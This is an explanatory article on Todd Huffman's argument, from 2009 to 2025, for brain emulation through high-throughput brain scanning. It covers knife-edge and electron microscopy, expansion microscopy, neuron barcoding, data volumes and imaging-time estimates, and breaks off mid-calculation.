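# Todd Huffman's case for brain emulation through high-throughput brain scanning

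## Who Todd Huffman is and what scanning a brain for emulation involves

Todd Huffman is an American technology entrepreneur who has argued since 2009 that fast, automated imaging of preserved brain tissue would let scientists map whole brains and, eventually, run working copies of them on computers. In a 2009 talk, however, he said that the microscope he was then turning into a product did not capture enough biological detail for an accurate emulation, and that a molecular-level scan of a human brain might not come until about 2070.

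Huffman earned a bachelor's degree in neuroscience in 2003 and a master's in bioinformatics in 2006. Between the two, he worked for about a year at the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, a cryonics organisation that preserves people at very low temperatures after legal death in the hope that later technology can recover them. He had signed up for preservation himself in 2002. According to Chana de Wolf's 2012 profile of him in Alcor's magazine, Cryonics, he left a doctoral programme, worked on communications projects in Afghanistan and Haiti, and then joined a group at Texas A&M University working on a microscope that photographs tissue as a diamond knife cuts it. He founded the company 3Scan to commercialise the microscope, in 2010 according to the magazine and in 2011 according to other accounts. He later co-founded E11 Bio, a nonprofit that maps brain tissue with light microscopes, and was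 its chief executive for a time.

Huffman's reasons for wanting brain scans are a little unusual even among cryonicists. He told Cryonics magazine that he found the classical picture of biological revival naive, and that preserved brains would more likely be used for "cognitive archeology", in which people in the future read a first-person view of history from the neural wiring.

The record of his argument is thin, consisting of an informal transcript of the 2009 talk, the 2012 interview, some recorded talks and one co-authored scientific paper from 2025. Typos such as "kinfe-edge" suggest that somebody typed the transcript in a hurry, so it is decent evidence of what Huffman argued but weaker evidence of any exact number he gave. Only the 2025 paper sets out methods that a reader can check.

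### Emulation and the 2008 roadmap

Whole brain emulation, often called mind uploading in popular writing, means running a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce its thought and behaviour. Huffman relies on the account in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a long technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that he and others call the roadmap. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. Huffman took part, as did Bruce McCormick, who pioneered the Texas A&M microscope.

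Sandberg and Bostrom separate emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also matches the internal causes that produce them. Their formal version starts from a system with a state x(t), inputs I and outputs O, which changes from one moment to the next by fixed rules:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f under a one-to-one pairing of the two systems' states. A model of a brain probably can't meet this strict standard, because brains are likely to be chaotic, so tiny initial differences would grow until two copies diverged. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller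 than the brain's own noise.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of progress since the roadmap, illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. The diary holds too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain, so the roadmap proposes scanning the brain tissue itself.

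The roadmap divides the work into three stages:

- **Scanning** covers preparing the brain, handling the pieces and imaging them at sufficient resolution.
- **Translation** turns the images into a software model. Programs clean up the images, trace the cells, identify synapses and cell types, and estimate the quantities the model needs, such as how strongly each connection acts.
- **Simulation** runs the model on a computer with enough memory and processing power, along with a simulated body and surroundings.

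Huffman said in 2009 that he was interested in scanning and half of translation, and that he was no good at the rest. He described his job as taking brain tissue, processing it and putting it into databases, so his half of translation presumably ends at the database. He considered turning the database into a running model an interesting and hard problem for other people.

Sandberg and Bostrom list what must be true for brain emulation to work. Brain activity must be computable, or any uncomputable parts must not affect behaviour. Scientists must be able to understand the model's smallest parts well enough to simulate them, and it must be possible to build a computer that can run the simulation. Simulating the brain and only some parts of the body must be enough to produce accurate behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom treat physicalism (the view that everything depends on the physical) as convenient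 but not strictly necessary. For an emulation to be conscious, the same mental state must also be able to arise in different physical materials.

Huffman's case rests mostly on two more assumptions. The first, which Sandberg and Bostrom call non-organicism, is that a builder needs to know the brain's parts and how they interact, but not how the whole produces thought. If that were false, a faster microscope would help much less, because builders would still lack the necessary theory. The second is scale separation, the idea that details below some size can be summarized rather than tracked individually. Computers have this property, so an emulator of an old computer can copy its bits and ignore the electric currents. In a turbulent fluid, though, nobody can predict the large-scale motion without following the small eddies. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if brains resemble the fluid in this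 respect, whole brain emulation is infeasible. The question was open in 2008, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details a faithful emulation needs as a central unresolved problem.

If there is a suitable scale, a scanner has to capture detail at that scale. The roadmap sets out eleven levels of detail at which someone might copy a brain. Level 1 includes only high-level descriptions of information processing, level 2 the connections between brain regions, and level 3 the average activity of groups of neurons. Level 4 includes individual neurons, with their firing properties and the changing states of their synapses. Level 5 adds the electrical details of the cell membrane, including ion channels, currents and voltages, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolic chemicals. The remaining levels cover proteins and gene expression (7), the states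 of protein complexes (8), their positions in the cell (9), single molecules (10) and quantum interactions (11).

An informal poll at the Oxford workshop produced a consensus around levels 4 to 6 and a target resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.) Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought that early emulations might need levels 8 or 9. A poll at a small workshop is weak evidence about biology, but the level required determines what a scan must capture. Sandberg and Bostrom reckoned that if level 5 or something coarser is enough, microscopes had already reached the necessary resolution by 2008, and the remaining problems were handling the tissue and the data and scaling up to large brains. Huffman's emphasis on speed makes the most sense in that case. If emulation needs the finer levels, sharper or faster pictures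 of cell shapes are of limited use, and scientists need ways to map proteins and other molecules across the whole brain. Huffman seems to have leaned toward the finer levels, since he said in the same talk that emulation would have to take in every scale from molecules to whole systems.

### From preserved tissue to a map

A neuron is a cell that carries signals. Its branching dendrites collect signals from other cells, and its axon, a thin fibre that can be very long, carries the neuron's own signal away from the cell body. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them.

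These parts are so small that they limit which microscopes can be used. Zanichelli and colleagues give the width of a synapse as 200 to 800 nanometres, the gap between its two sides as 20 to 30, and the thinnest axons as about 50. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate two points closer together than about 250 nanometres side by side, or about 550 in depth, because light waves spread out and blur the image. With the right stain, a large synapse may show up as a smudge, but the gap inside it is not visible, and several thin axons running next to each other merge into one. The viewer then cannot tell which axon reaches which synapse, which is the information that makes up a connectome.

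Electron microscopy (EM) avoids this limit by using electrons instead of light. By 1944 it could resolve details finer than 2 nanometres. Connectomics researchers usually ask for voxels, the smallest volume elements of a 3D image, of 10 to 20 nanometres on a side. Expansion microscopy, which Huffman later worked on, instead swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve the fine structure.

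Researchers usually map a brain after death. Technicians fix the tissue chemically to preserve its structure and stain it. For electron microscopy, they use heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes stand out. They embed the tissue in plastic, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice. This is called destructive scanning because it cuts the brain apart. Sandberg and Bostrom judged it the simplest approach technically, because dead, fixed tissue tolerates freezing, cutting and intense beams that a living brain would not.

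Software then aligns the images, correcting for slices that have shifted or stretched, and stacks them into a single volume. A segmentation program divides the volume into separate cells by following each membrane from slice to slice. The program may split one neuron into fragments, so that some of its connections disappear from the map, or merge two neurons into one, which adds false connections. *ConnectomeBench* (2025), a test of whether language models can help correct these errors, traces some of them to missing, damaged or unevenly stained slices. Proofreaders look for both kinds of error in a 3D viewer and repair them largely by hand.

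All this takes far less labour than it once did. According to the roadmap, tracing membranes by hand takes one to two hours per cubic micrometre (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). A cubic millimetre contains a billion of those, so tracing one by hand would take one to two billion hours. With automatic segmentation, the FlyWire project finished the brain of an adult fruit fly with about 33 person-years of proofreading, by the count of Zanichelli and colleagues. Even so, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, call manual correction the current bottleneck in scaling up EM connectomics. This matters for any argument that rests on faster scanning, because a quicker microscope delivers images sooner but doesn't speed up the proofreading needed to finish the map.

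### How much data a scan produces

The size of a scan depends on how much tissue there is and how small the voxels are. At one byte per voxel,

bytes = tissue volume / voxel volume

At one byte per voxel, a scan of one cubic millimetre of brain tissue with voxels 1 micrometre on a side takes up one gigabyte, because 1,000 voxels fit along each edge, making a billion in total. With 18-nanometre voxels, which are small enough to show synapses, about 55,600 fit along each edge, making about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ in total. The scan then takes up about 171 terabytes, or 171,000 gigabytes.

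Halving the side of a voxel multiplies the data by eight, because twice as many voxels fit along each of the three edges. Going from 18 to 9 nanometres would turn those 171 terabytes into about 1,370. The same formula applies to the roadmap's 5 × 5 × 50 nanometre voxel, although it is not a cube. Its volume is 1,250 cubic nanometres, compared with 5,832 for the 18-nanometre cube, so it yields nearly five times as much data.

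One byte per voxel is a convention that real projects depart from. Zanichelli and colleagues allow two bytes, which doubles every storage figure, and a scan in several colours needs that amount for each colour. They also cite a compression method that shrinks EM images by a factor of up to 128 without impairing later neuron tracing.

Brain volumes also need care, especially for the fruit fly. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, the main FlyWire paper (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024), gives 0.0175 cubic millimetres, but this covers only the neuropil, the dense tangle of fibres and synapses, and excludes the surrounding cell bodies. For the whole fly brain, Zanichelli and colleagues use about 0.04 cubic millimetres, and *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster* gives about 0.08. A mouse brain is roughly 500 cubic millimetres (some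 measurements are nearer 420 to 460), and a human brain is about 1,200,000.

| Brain | Volume (mm³) | Data at 1 micrometre | Data at 18 nanometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly (neuropil only) | 0.0175 | 17.5 megabytes | 3 terabytes |
| Mouse | about 500 | 500 gigabytes | 86 petabytes |
| Human | about 1,200,000 | 1.2 petabytes | 206 exabytes |

A petabyte is a thousand terabytes, and an exabyte is a thousand petabytes. Scanning time also grows in proportion to volume. At the same speed and resolution, a machine that scanned the fly's neuropil in one day would need about 78 years for a mouse brain and about 188,000 years for a human one.

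## Huffman's case from 2009 to 2019 for automated slicing and imaging

Huffman made his fullest early case for brain scanning in his 2009 talk at the H+ Summit, a conference for transhumanists (people who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans). He argued that seeing biology in three dimensions requires slicing it, which is laborious by hand and compresses the tissue, and that machines can do the job quickly and cleanly. Once the images were good enough, he said, software could trace the cells in them, and researchers could then work out the numbers that a simulation needs. At the time, he had a working machine for low resolution and was optimistic about someone else's machine for high resolution, but he had only a rough idea of how to get the numbers.

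### The knife-edge scanning microscope

The Texas A&M instrument that Huffman was commercialising is called the knife-edge scanning microscope (KESM). Pesavento, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Knife-Edge Scanning Microscopy for Bright-Field Multi-Cubic Centimeter Analysis of Microvasculature*, describe the version that 3Scan built:

1. Technicians stain the tissue, soak it in resin and harden the resin in an oven to make a solid block.
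2. A motorised stage pushes the block, under water, past a fixed diamond knife, which shaves off a strip 2 millimetres wide.
3. A light behind the knife shines through the diamond and then through the strip as it slides over the blade.
4. A microscope aimed at the blade records the strip one line at a time, so the picture builds up as the cut proceeds.
5. A current of water carries the used strip away to a filter. The stage then lines up the next strip, and after finishing a whole face it raises the block by the thickness of one slice.

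The camera photographs each piece of tissue as it is cut, before handling can fold or tear it. The stage is accurate to about 0.3 micrometres, so software can stack the images with almost no realignment. However, nobody can retake a bad image.

Huffman said the microscope could image a cubic centimetre of tissue in about three days, with voxels smaller than a micrometre. This is close to the 100 hours that the microscope's inventors, McCormick and Mayerich, gave in *Three-Dimensional Imaging Using Knife-Edge Scanning Microscopy* for about a cubic centimetre sampled every 300 nanometres. McCormick's earlier paper, *Development of the Brain Tissue Scanner* (2002), had set a target of under a month for a mouse brain. These figures seem to describe the instrument running at full speed and to leave out the days of preparation beforehand.

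Huffman showed neurons from a mouse brain, including Purkinje cells, whose flat, branching dendrites lie in parallel planes in the cerebellum. He wanted to use such images to draw circuit diagrams of long-range connections, since other methods were good only for small volumes. He also co-wrote the laboratory's published protocol with Choe, Mayerich and colleagues. *Specimen Preparation, Imaging, and Analysis Protocols for Knife-edge Scanning Microscopy* covers the whole process, from preparing the brain to analysing the data.

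### Why the KESM can't produce a connectome

The neurons in those images had a Golgi stain, which darkens whole cells, including their branches, but only about 1% of the neurons in a block. This sparseness lets researchers follow a single fibre, which would be impossible if every neuron were dark. It also rules out a connectome, because if each neuron is stained independently, both neurons in a connection will be stained in only about 1 in 10,000 cases.

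A stain that marked every neuron wouldn't help much, because the microscope uses ordinary light. The voxels in the 3Scan paper measure 0.7 × 0.7 × 5 micrometres. Each has the volume of about 420,000 of the 18-nanometre voxels that show synapses, and a hundred of the thinnest axons could be stacked within its 5-micrometre depth.

Sandberg and Bostrom also cite cutting damage up to 5 micrometres wide where neighbouring columns of tissue meet. They warn that software could lose track of long axons that cross many of these gaps, which is a problem for an instrument whose main attraction was tracing long-range wiring.

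Huffman conceded that the KESM "doesn't see enough biology" for an accurate emulation. This was more careful than Sandberg and Bostrom's earlier statement that the KESM or its electron-microscope rival should make a detailed connectome possible "in the very near future".

### Slicing brains onto tape

That rival was the Automatic Tape-Collecting Lathe Ultramicrotome, or ATLUM, a prototype from Harvard University. Kenneth Hayworth, who helped develop it, was apparently in the audience, and Huffman invited him to interrupt. Huffman also mentioned machines that photograph the top of a block, remove a thin layer and photograph the next one. He thought ATLUM had more promise in the long run.

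ATLUM works like a lathe. Technicians mount a small piece of plastic-embedded tissue on a steel axle, and a diamond knife peels off one slice per revolution. By Sandberg and Bostrom's account, the slices can be thinner than 40 nanometres. Each slice floats onto a small pool of water, where a moving plastic tape picks it up. Technicians then stain the tape with heavy metals and put it under a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons over the surface one point at a time.

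The tape matters to Huffman's argument because it separates slicing from imaging. Once the slices are in storage, any number of microscopes can work on them at once, and researchers can image them again later. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a further shortcut, in which researchers image everything coarsely and then use full resolution only where a chosen neuron runs. For a circuit of a few hundred cells, that might mean imaging a thousandth of the tissue at full resolution. An emulation of the whole brain gains much less, since every neuron is of interest. Their estimate for a human brain assumes that a tenth of the tissue is imaged at full resolution.

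Huffman said that ATLUM took about a week to slice "one mm" of tissue and that imaging the same tissue took about a decade, which made imaging the rate-limiting step. The transcript is garbled here, but he very likely meant a cubic millimetre. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that ten cubic millimetres would take about three months to slice and 200 years to image, or nine days and 20 years per cubic millimetre. The slicing figures agree well, and the imaging figures differ by a factor of two, which is tolerable for a talk. Both slicing figures were projections, though. The largest piece ATLUM had cut by 2008 was a tenth of a cubic millimetre.

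At these speeds, one slicer would cut enough tissue for about 520 microscopes. Huffman expected help from the semiconductor industry, and said that instruments about 1,000 times faster were about to reach the market. Chipmakers wanted to draw finer circuits with electron beams, but a single beam was too slow, so several groups were developing machines with hundreds or thousands of beams. With some changes, these machines could also photograph tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom were a little more cautious, writing that a 1,000-beam microscope seemed achievable within ten years.

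Huffman's figures can be scaled up to whole brains, assuming one slicer and one microscope:

| Tissue | Slicing | Imaging in 2009 | Imaging 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cubic millimetre | 1 week | 10 years | 4 days |
| Mouse brain | 10 years | 5,000 years | 5 years |
| Human brain | 23,000 years | 12 million years | 12,000 years |

With the speed-up, a modest laboratory could have sliced and imaged a mouse brain using a few machines, and slicing would have become the slower step. A human brain would still need an industrial effort, with a thousand fast microscopes running for 12 years and a thousand slicers for 23. Sandberg and Bostrom get both jobs down to under four years, but only by assuming slicers ten times faster and full-resolution imaging of a tenth of the tissue.

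Calling imaging the rate-limiting step was fair when comparing it with slicing, but is more doubtful for the whole route to a connectome. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the bottleneck lay more in processing and interpreting images than in getting them. In his own 2009 talk, Sandberg said that nobody could yet scan a large volume and that interpreting the scans would take a lot of development. Huffman covered interpretation in a couple of sentences, playing a video that moved through the tissue slice by slice and saying that if you can follow a fibre with your eyes, algorithms can reconstruct it. That is probably true of most fibres, but tracing a neuron's wiring takes thousands of such judgements in a row, which is why segmentations still need proofreading.

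### Where the 2070 date comes from

Huffman estimated that a molecular-level scan of a human brain would come in about 2070. He said that this assumed a lot of work on the problem, and that it was a very long time even for transhumanists.

He spoke of estimates that "we" had put together, which suggests he meant the roadmap. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, lists him among the roadmap's contributors. But Sandberg and Bostrom give no date for a molecular scan. The closest match is their forecast of computer storage, which gives 2069 as the earliest year when a million dollars would buy enough memory to record the type, position and velocity of every molecule in a human brain. They assume 10²⁵ molecules at 31 bytes each.

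If that is the source, then the 2070 date is a forecast about the price of memory. It assumes that memory per dollar keeps growing tenfold every 4.8 years for six decades, and it gives little indication of when anyone could build the scanner. For a complete molecular scan, Sandberg and Bostrom could suggest only taking a brain apart molecule by molecule with tiny machines, and they noted that nobody had produced a detailed design for this.

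Even if a brain were scanned in 2070, the same forecasts put the computing power to run it at that level of detail no earlier than 2111. For a model of the cells' electrical behaviour, they put affordable memory in 2019 and sufficient computing power in 2033 or 2068, depending on the kind of computer. The dates differ by decades depending on the level of detail, and nobody knew how much detail an emulation would need.

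### Reading a simulation's parameters from mitochondria

Even if a scan produces a complete wiring diagram, a simulation also needs data on how strongly each synapse acts and how each cell responds. Sandberg and Bostrom call estimating such parameters from images the hardest and least understood issue in interpreting a scan. Huffman proposed inferring them from mitochondria, which produce most of a cell's energy supply in the form of a molecule called ATP.

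Huffman reasoned that a cell can't direct ATP to where it is needed, so it has to move its mitochondria. Neurons do this in response to learning, he said, within about five minutes. Mitochondria are easy to see in electron microscope images, so a researcher could map them, model the cell's metabolism and use the result to fill in the parameters. He described this as a possible path to a simulation, but "not all the way to emulation".

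The idea has some merit. Passing signals takes energy, so a stretch of neuron with many mitochondria has probably been busier than one with few. But the energy a synapse uses each second depends on both how many signals it handles and how much energy each one takes. If the energy per signal rises in proportion to the synapse's strength, a synapse that passes ten weak signals a second needs about as much energy as one that passes two signals five times as strong. The mitochondria would at best indicate the product of use and strength, but a simulation requires the strength by itself.

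Energy supply also doesn't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits its target, which chemical it releases, or how its response changes when signals arrive in quick succession. A single mitochondrion often serves many synapses, so its position is weak evidence about any one of them. And if mitochondria move within minutes, their positions may reflect brain activity shortly before death, or the process of dying, better than they reflect a memory from decades earlier.

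A more promising version would use the mitochondria as one constraint among several. A researcher could run a simulation, predict how much energy each part of each cell would use, and adjust the parameters until the predictions matched the mitochondria in the scan. Synapse shapes would also help, since they usually distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones. But many different parameter settings might fit. Sandberg and Bostrom cite experiments in which models of a neuron with different sets of electrical properties produced the same activity.

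Sandberg and Bostrom also describe "silent" synapses, which lack a receptor needed for normal signalling but look the same as working ones in electron microscope images. These would make a good test of Huffman's idea. Researchers could measure the strength of some synapses in living tissue, including silent ones, then image the same tissue and check whether the mitochondria predict strength better than the synapses' size and shape do. Huffman offered no such data in the talk, so his proposal is best read as a hypothesis. For silent synapses, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested the more direct method of staining the tissue for the missing receptor.

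### The 2012 interview and talks

By 2012 Huffman was running 3Scan and describing a larger machine. He told the magazine Cryonics that the first KESM could take at most a cubic centimetre of tissue, about the size of a mouse brain, which yielded about a terabyte of data. The new machine could take around 125 cubic centimetres, enough for a small primate brain, and would yield several hundred terabytes.

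A terabyte is much less than the 15 terabytes that Sandberg and Bostrom give for a mouse brain. At one byte per voxel, a terabyte corresponds to voxels one micrometre on a side, so Huffman was probably counting compressed images or a coarser scan. The new capacity was still about a tenth of a human brain. At the speed he had quoted in 2009, filling it would have taken just over a year of continuous cutting.

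In the same interview, he said that the KESM's original goal was to reconstruct neural connections on a large scale, and he put forward his idea of "cognitive archeology". Someone who hopes to wake up as an emulation needs a scan good enough to produce a model that runs and behaves like the original person, but a future historian might be content with fragments of memory, such as what a place looked like or how people felt about an event. Even recovering fragments would require reading memories from wiring, and Huffman admitted that exactly how this would happen was unknown. He thought adding to humanity's knowledge was worthwhile even if he never saw the future himself.

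That October he spoke at Alcor's 40th anniversary conference about advances in neuroscience and their implications for cryonics. According to the conference report in Cryonics (2013), he showed KESM images of blood vessels and cell bodies and said that 3Scan was working on fluorescence imaging, antibody staining, embedding and software to reconstruct neurons. Antibodies can mark particular proteins, so this work partly addressed his complaint that the microscope didn't show enough biology. The benefits he claimed for cryonics were modest. Neuroscientists would have more structural data, and cryonicists could reconstruct and evaluate their procedures, presumably by checking how well they had preserved the tissue.

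Huffman also gave a talk called "Wide and Deep" at the 2012 conference of Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation whose board he had served on. The encyclopedia entry *Todd Huffman* describes it only as a presentation on 3Scan's microscope technology, so it doesn't show whether he had changed any of his estimates.

### 3Scan's move to pathology and drug discovery

3Scan raised about $22 million and grew to about 35 employees, but most of its customers were not mapping brains. It sold imaging to drug companies and researchers who wanted to see whole pieces of tissue in three dimensions instead of a few slices on glass.

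In one example of this work, Pesavento and colleagues filled a mouse's blood vessels with India ink, imaged the brain and compared two small cubes of it. Vessels took up 1.07% of the forebrain cube and 3.18% of the cerebellum cube, although one large vessel may account for much of the difference. Because the comparison used only two cubes from one brain, it is more a demonstration of the method than a finding about mice.

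The KESM is much better suited to imaging blood vessels than neural wiring. The ink can reach the whole network of vessels, whereas a Golgi stain marks one neuron in a hundred. Even the smallest vessels are also several micrometres wide. Pesavento and colleagues present the microscope as a tool for pathologists and for drug research, with possible uses in studying Alzheimer's disease, diabetes and cancer.

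The machine didn't get closer to what emulation needs. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom had reported slices half a micrometre thick. The 3Scan microscope could still cut that thin, but the brain images in the 2017 paper used slices of 5 micrometres, ten times as thick. Its stage could handle blocks of up to 50 × 50 × 20 millimetres, or 50 cubic centimetres, although the same paper also claims a capacity of over 100. Both figures are below the 125 cubic centimetres Huffman gave in 2012.

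In June 2019, 3Scan combined with Transcriptic, a company that ran automated laboratories, to form Strateos, which sold services for drug discovery. Huffman had said ten years earlier that the KESM wouldn't be enough, and his hopes for a connectome rested on electron microscopes that 3Scan didn't build, so the merger doesn't show that brain scanning for emulation had been tested and failed. The company showed that customers would pay for automated slicing and imaging. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected money for scanning technology to depend on research budgets unless somebody found medical or other uses for it, and 3Scan found some. But those customers didn't need to see synapses, so serving them gave the company little reason to make its voxels smaller.

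## Huffman's case from 2021 to 2025 for faster light microscopy

In 2009 Huffman hoped that electron microscopes would produce a connectome. E11 Bio, the nonprofit he co-founded in Alameda, California, uses light microscopes instead. It aims to make maps of mammalian brains cheap enough to be routine, starting with the mouse. Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* dates the nonprofit's founding to 2021, while Balwit's *Barcoding Brains* dates it to 2022 and credits the launch to the biotechnologist Andrew Payne.

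Electron microscopy needs very thin slices because electrons barely penetrate tissue, and every lost or folded slice leaves a gap in the map. Light can pass through a thick block if it is transparent, so light microscopy needs far fewer cuts. The equipment is also cheaper. Balwit puts the price of an electron microscope at about $1 million, not including a room shielded from vibration and electromagnetic interference. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) estimated that light microscopy could match the resolution and speed of electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost, though he was describing his own group's method.

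The other attraction of light microscopy is colour. Electron microscope images are grey and mostly show membranes, whereas fluorescent dyes can mark chosen molecules. This partly addresses Huffman's complaint that the KESM didn't capture enough biology. A simulation of a neuron's electrical behaviour depends on which ion channels the neuron has and where they are, and Payne says labelling could capture their placement.

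Ordinary light still blurs anything closer together than about 250 nanometres. E11 gets around this by making the tissue bigger.

### Expansion microscopy

Technicians soak a piece of preserved brain in the ingredients of a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies. The gel forms a mesh throughout the tissue and binds to its proteins. The technicians then wash out fats and sodium ions and add water. Negative charges along the mesh repel one another, so the gel swells in every direction and carries the proteins with it. The sample is now mostly water, which makes it transparent.

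Two points 60 nanometres apart end up 270 nanometres apart after 4.5-fold expansion, just far enough for a light microscope to separate them. In general,

effective resolution = microscope's resolution / expansion factor

With 24-fold expansion, the 250-nanometre limit shrinks to about 10 nanometres. But the volume grows with the cube of the expansion factor, so a microscope has to image 91 times as much volume at 4.5-fold expansion and 13,824 times as much at 24-fold. A human brain expanded 24-fold would be more than 3.5 metres long.

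The gel also has to swell evenly, or the map will be distorted. Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Nanoscale volumetric fluorescence imaging via photochemical sectioning*, measured errors of about 1 to 5% in their gel. Washing out the fats removes much of the membrane that normally marks the boundaries between cells, so researchers need other stains to outline the cells.

### Identifying neurons by barcode

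Expansion makes the wiring visible, but somebody or something still has to trace it. E11's answer is to give each neuron a molecular label that is readable anywhere along its length:

1. Researchers make genes for a set of small protein tags, pack them into harmless viruses and inject these into a living brain.
2. Each neuron takes up a random selection of the genes and makes the matching tags, which spread through its dendrites and axon.
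3. After the animal's death, technicians preserve and expand the tissue.
4. They wash in antibodies that carry fluorescent dyes and stick to particular tags, photograph the tissue, and repeat the process with antibodies for other tags.
5. Software records which tags are present at each point. That combination is the neuron's barcode.

If a piece of axon contains tags 1, 4, 5, 11 and 17 and no others, and exactly one cell body 3 millimetres away has the same combination, the two very likely belong to the same neuron. Nobody has to trace the axon between them. Tracing it in electron microscope images would mean following it through at least 75,000 slices, each 40 nanometres thick, and a mistake at any slice could attach the axon to the wrong cell. Barcodes can also match the pieces of a neuron on either side of a damaged patch.

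Payne's example uses 18 tags, each either present or absent, which gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. If every tag has an even chance of entering every neuron, a neuron among 1,000 labelled ones has about a 0.4% chance of sharing its barcode with another, which is good enough for a small experiment. But a mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so each would share its barcode with about 270 others. Reducing a neuron's chance of sharing its barcode to below 1% would take 33 tags.

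Uneven uptake makes duplicates more common. If each tag enters only 30% of neurons, the chance that two given neurons have the same barcode is (0.3² + 0.7²)¹⁸, or about 1 in 18,000. Misreading a single faint tag in a thin axon could also prevent a correct match. Payne planned to increase barcode diversity about tenfold a year.

According to E11 Bio (2025), colouring cells with fluorescent proteins gives only a few hundred distinguishable hues. Barcodes made of nucleic acids such as RNA can be far more varied, but they aren't dense enough throughout a cell to show its shape. Protein tags fill the cell, so they can identify it and help to outline it.

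A more basic difficulty for emulation is that only living cells can make the tags. Barcoding a person's brain would mean getting viruses into nearly every neuron before death, so it can't be done with the brains that Alcor has already preserved. Faster tracing of barcoded mice could still teach researchers a lot about brains, but it wouldn't directly provide a way to scan Huffman's own.

### The 2023 talk and the search for intermediate goals

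In May 2023, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes ambitious technologies, held a workshop on whole brain emulation in Oxfordshire. Huffman was one of about thirty participants. According to the institute's summary of a talk he gave about E11, he said the group had matched neurons at an injection site to their projections up to 3 millimetres away without examining the tissue in between, and had used expansion microscopy to confirm synapses.

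This is an advance on following a fibre by eye through a video, which was Huffman's illustration in 2009. But the summary doesn't include how many projections the group matched or how many matches were wrong, so it is evidence that the idea can work, but not of how well. Barcodes may let researchers skip tracing a fibre between two points, but they would still have to image the path between them, because a full connectome needs every synapse along the way.

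Huffman aimed to make neuroscience investigations 100 times faster and cheaper within five years, by 2028. In December 2024, Payne still gave a five-year timeline for cutting the cost of a mouse connectome 100-fold. Balwit puts the goal at $100 million, compared with an estimate of $10 billion from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity.

He was also looking for intermediate goals that would justify work on emulation. A mouse connectome is a better goal than serving 3Scan's customers, who had no need to see synapses, because it requires finer images and better tracing. Funders may also want it for research on brain disorders, whether or not they care about uploading.

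Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) gives AI safety as another reason to hurry, because emulations copied from human brains might be software minds with human values. It also warns that the neuroscience involved could speed up the development of other, less safe AI.

### The 2025 comparison of microscopes

The workshop's participants voted to give their top grant, $3,000, to a proposed survey of brain-imaging methods. Logan Collins, a biomedical engineer, and Randal Koene of Carboncopies also attended, so the survey probably led to a 2025 paper by Collins, Huffman and Koene. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, published in Cell Reports Methods, compares how long different microscopes would take to image whole mouse and human brains.

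Collins and colleagues assume that a connectome is potentially traceable if the voxels are under 18 nanometres on every side, or under 13 × 13 × 46 nanometres if they are not cubes. They base this on earlier projects that traced neurons at similar voxel sizes. For expanded tissue, they measure voxels at the tissue's original scale. They call the resulting figures best cases, since a small voxel doesn't guarantee a sharp image, and tracing also depends on the staining, the condition of the tissue and the software.

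A scan with 18-nanometre voxels produces about 170,000 times as much data per cubic centimetre as the KESM did, based on Huffman's 2012 figure of one terabyte.

Collins and colleagues estimate that, at the 2023 price of $11 a terabyte, hard disks for such a scan would cost about $943,000 for a mouse brain (85.7 petabytes) and $2.26 billion for a human one (205.7 exabytes). These figures exclude computers, electricity and backup copies. The fastest electron microscope in the paper produces voxels with a tenth of the volume, so its raw images of a mouse brain would fill ten times as many disks. Compressing the images would reduce the storage needed, as would shrinking them once they had served their purpose.

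### What $100 million of microscopes could do

The paper's most striking numbers are for a laboratory that spends $100 million on the fastest available instruments. The last two rows of this table correct mistakes in two of the published calculations.

| | Beam-deflection electron microscope | Lattice light-sheet microscope with expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Number of microscopes | 200 | 333 |
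| Mouse brain, as published | 0.69 years | 0.014 years |
| Human brain, as published | 1,667 years | 34 years |
| Mouse brain, corrected | about 1 year | about 0.11 years |
| Human brain, corrected | about 2,400 years | about 270 years |

The electron microscopy figures come from *Fast imaging of millimeter-scale areas with beam deflection transmission electron microscopy* (Zheng, Own and colleagues, 2024), which Koene co-wrote. The microscope it describes sends electrons through a slice and onto a camera that captures only a tiny area at a time. Older versions moved the slice after every picture and paused until it stopped shaking. The new one bends the beam to nine neighbouring spots before moving the slice, which roughly triples the overall speed.

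Zheng and colleagues project that four of these microscopes could image a cubic millimetre in 24 days of non-stop work, or 37 days if they ran 65% of the time. The slower rate comes to 148 microscope-days per cubic millimetre. For a mouse brain and 200 microscopes,

148 × 500 / 200 = 370 days

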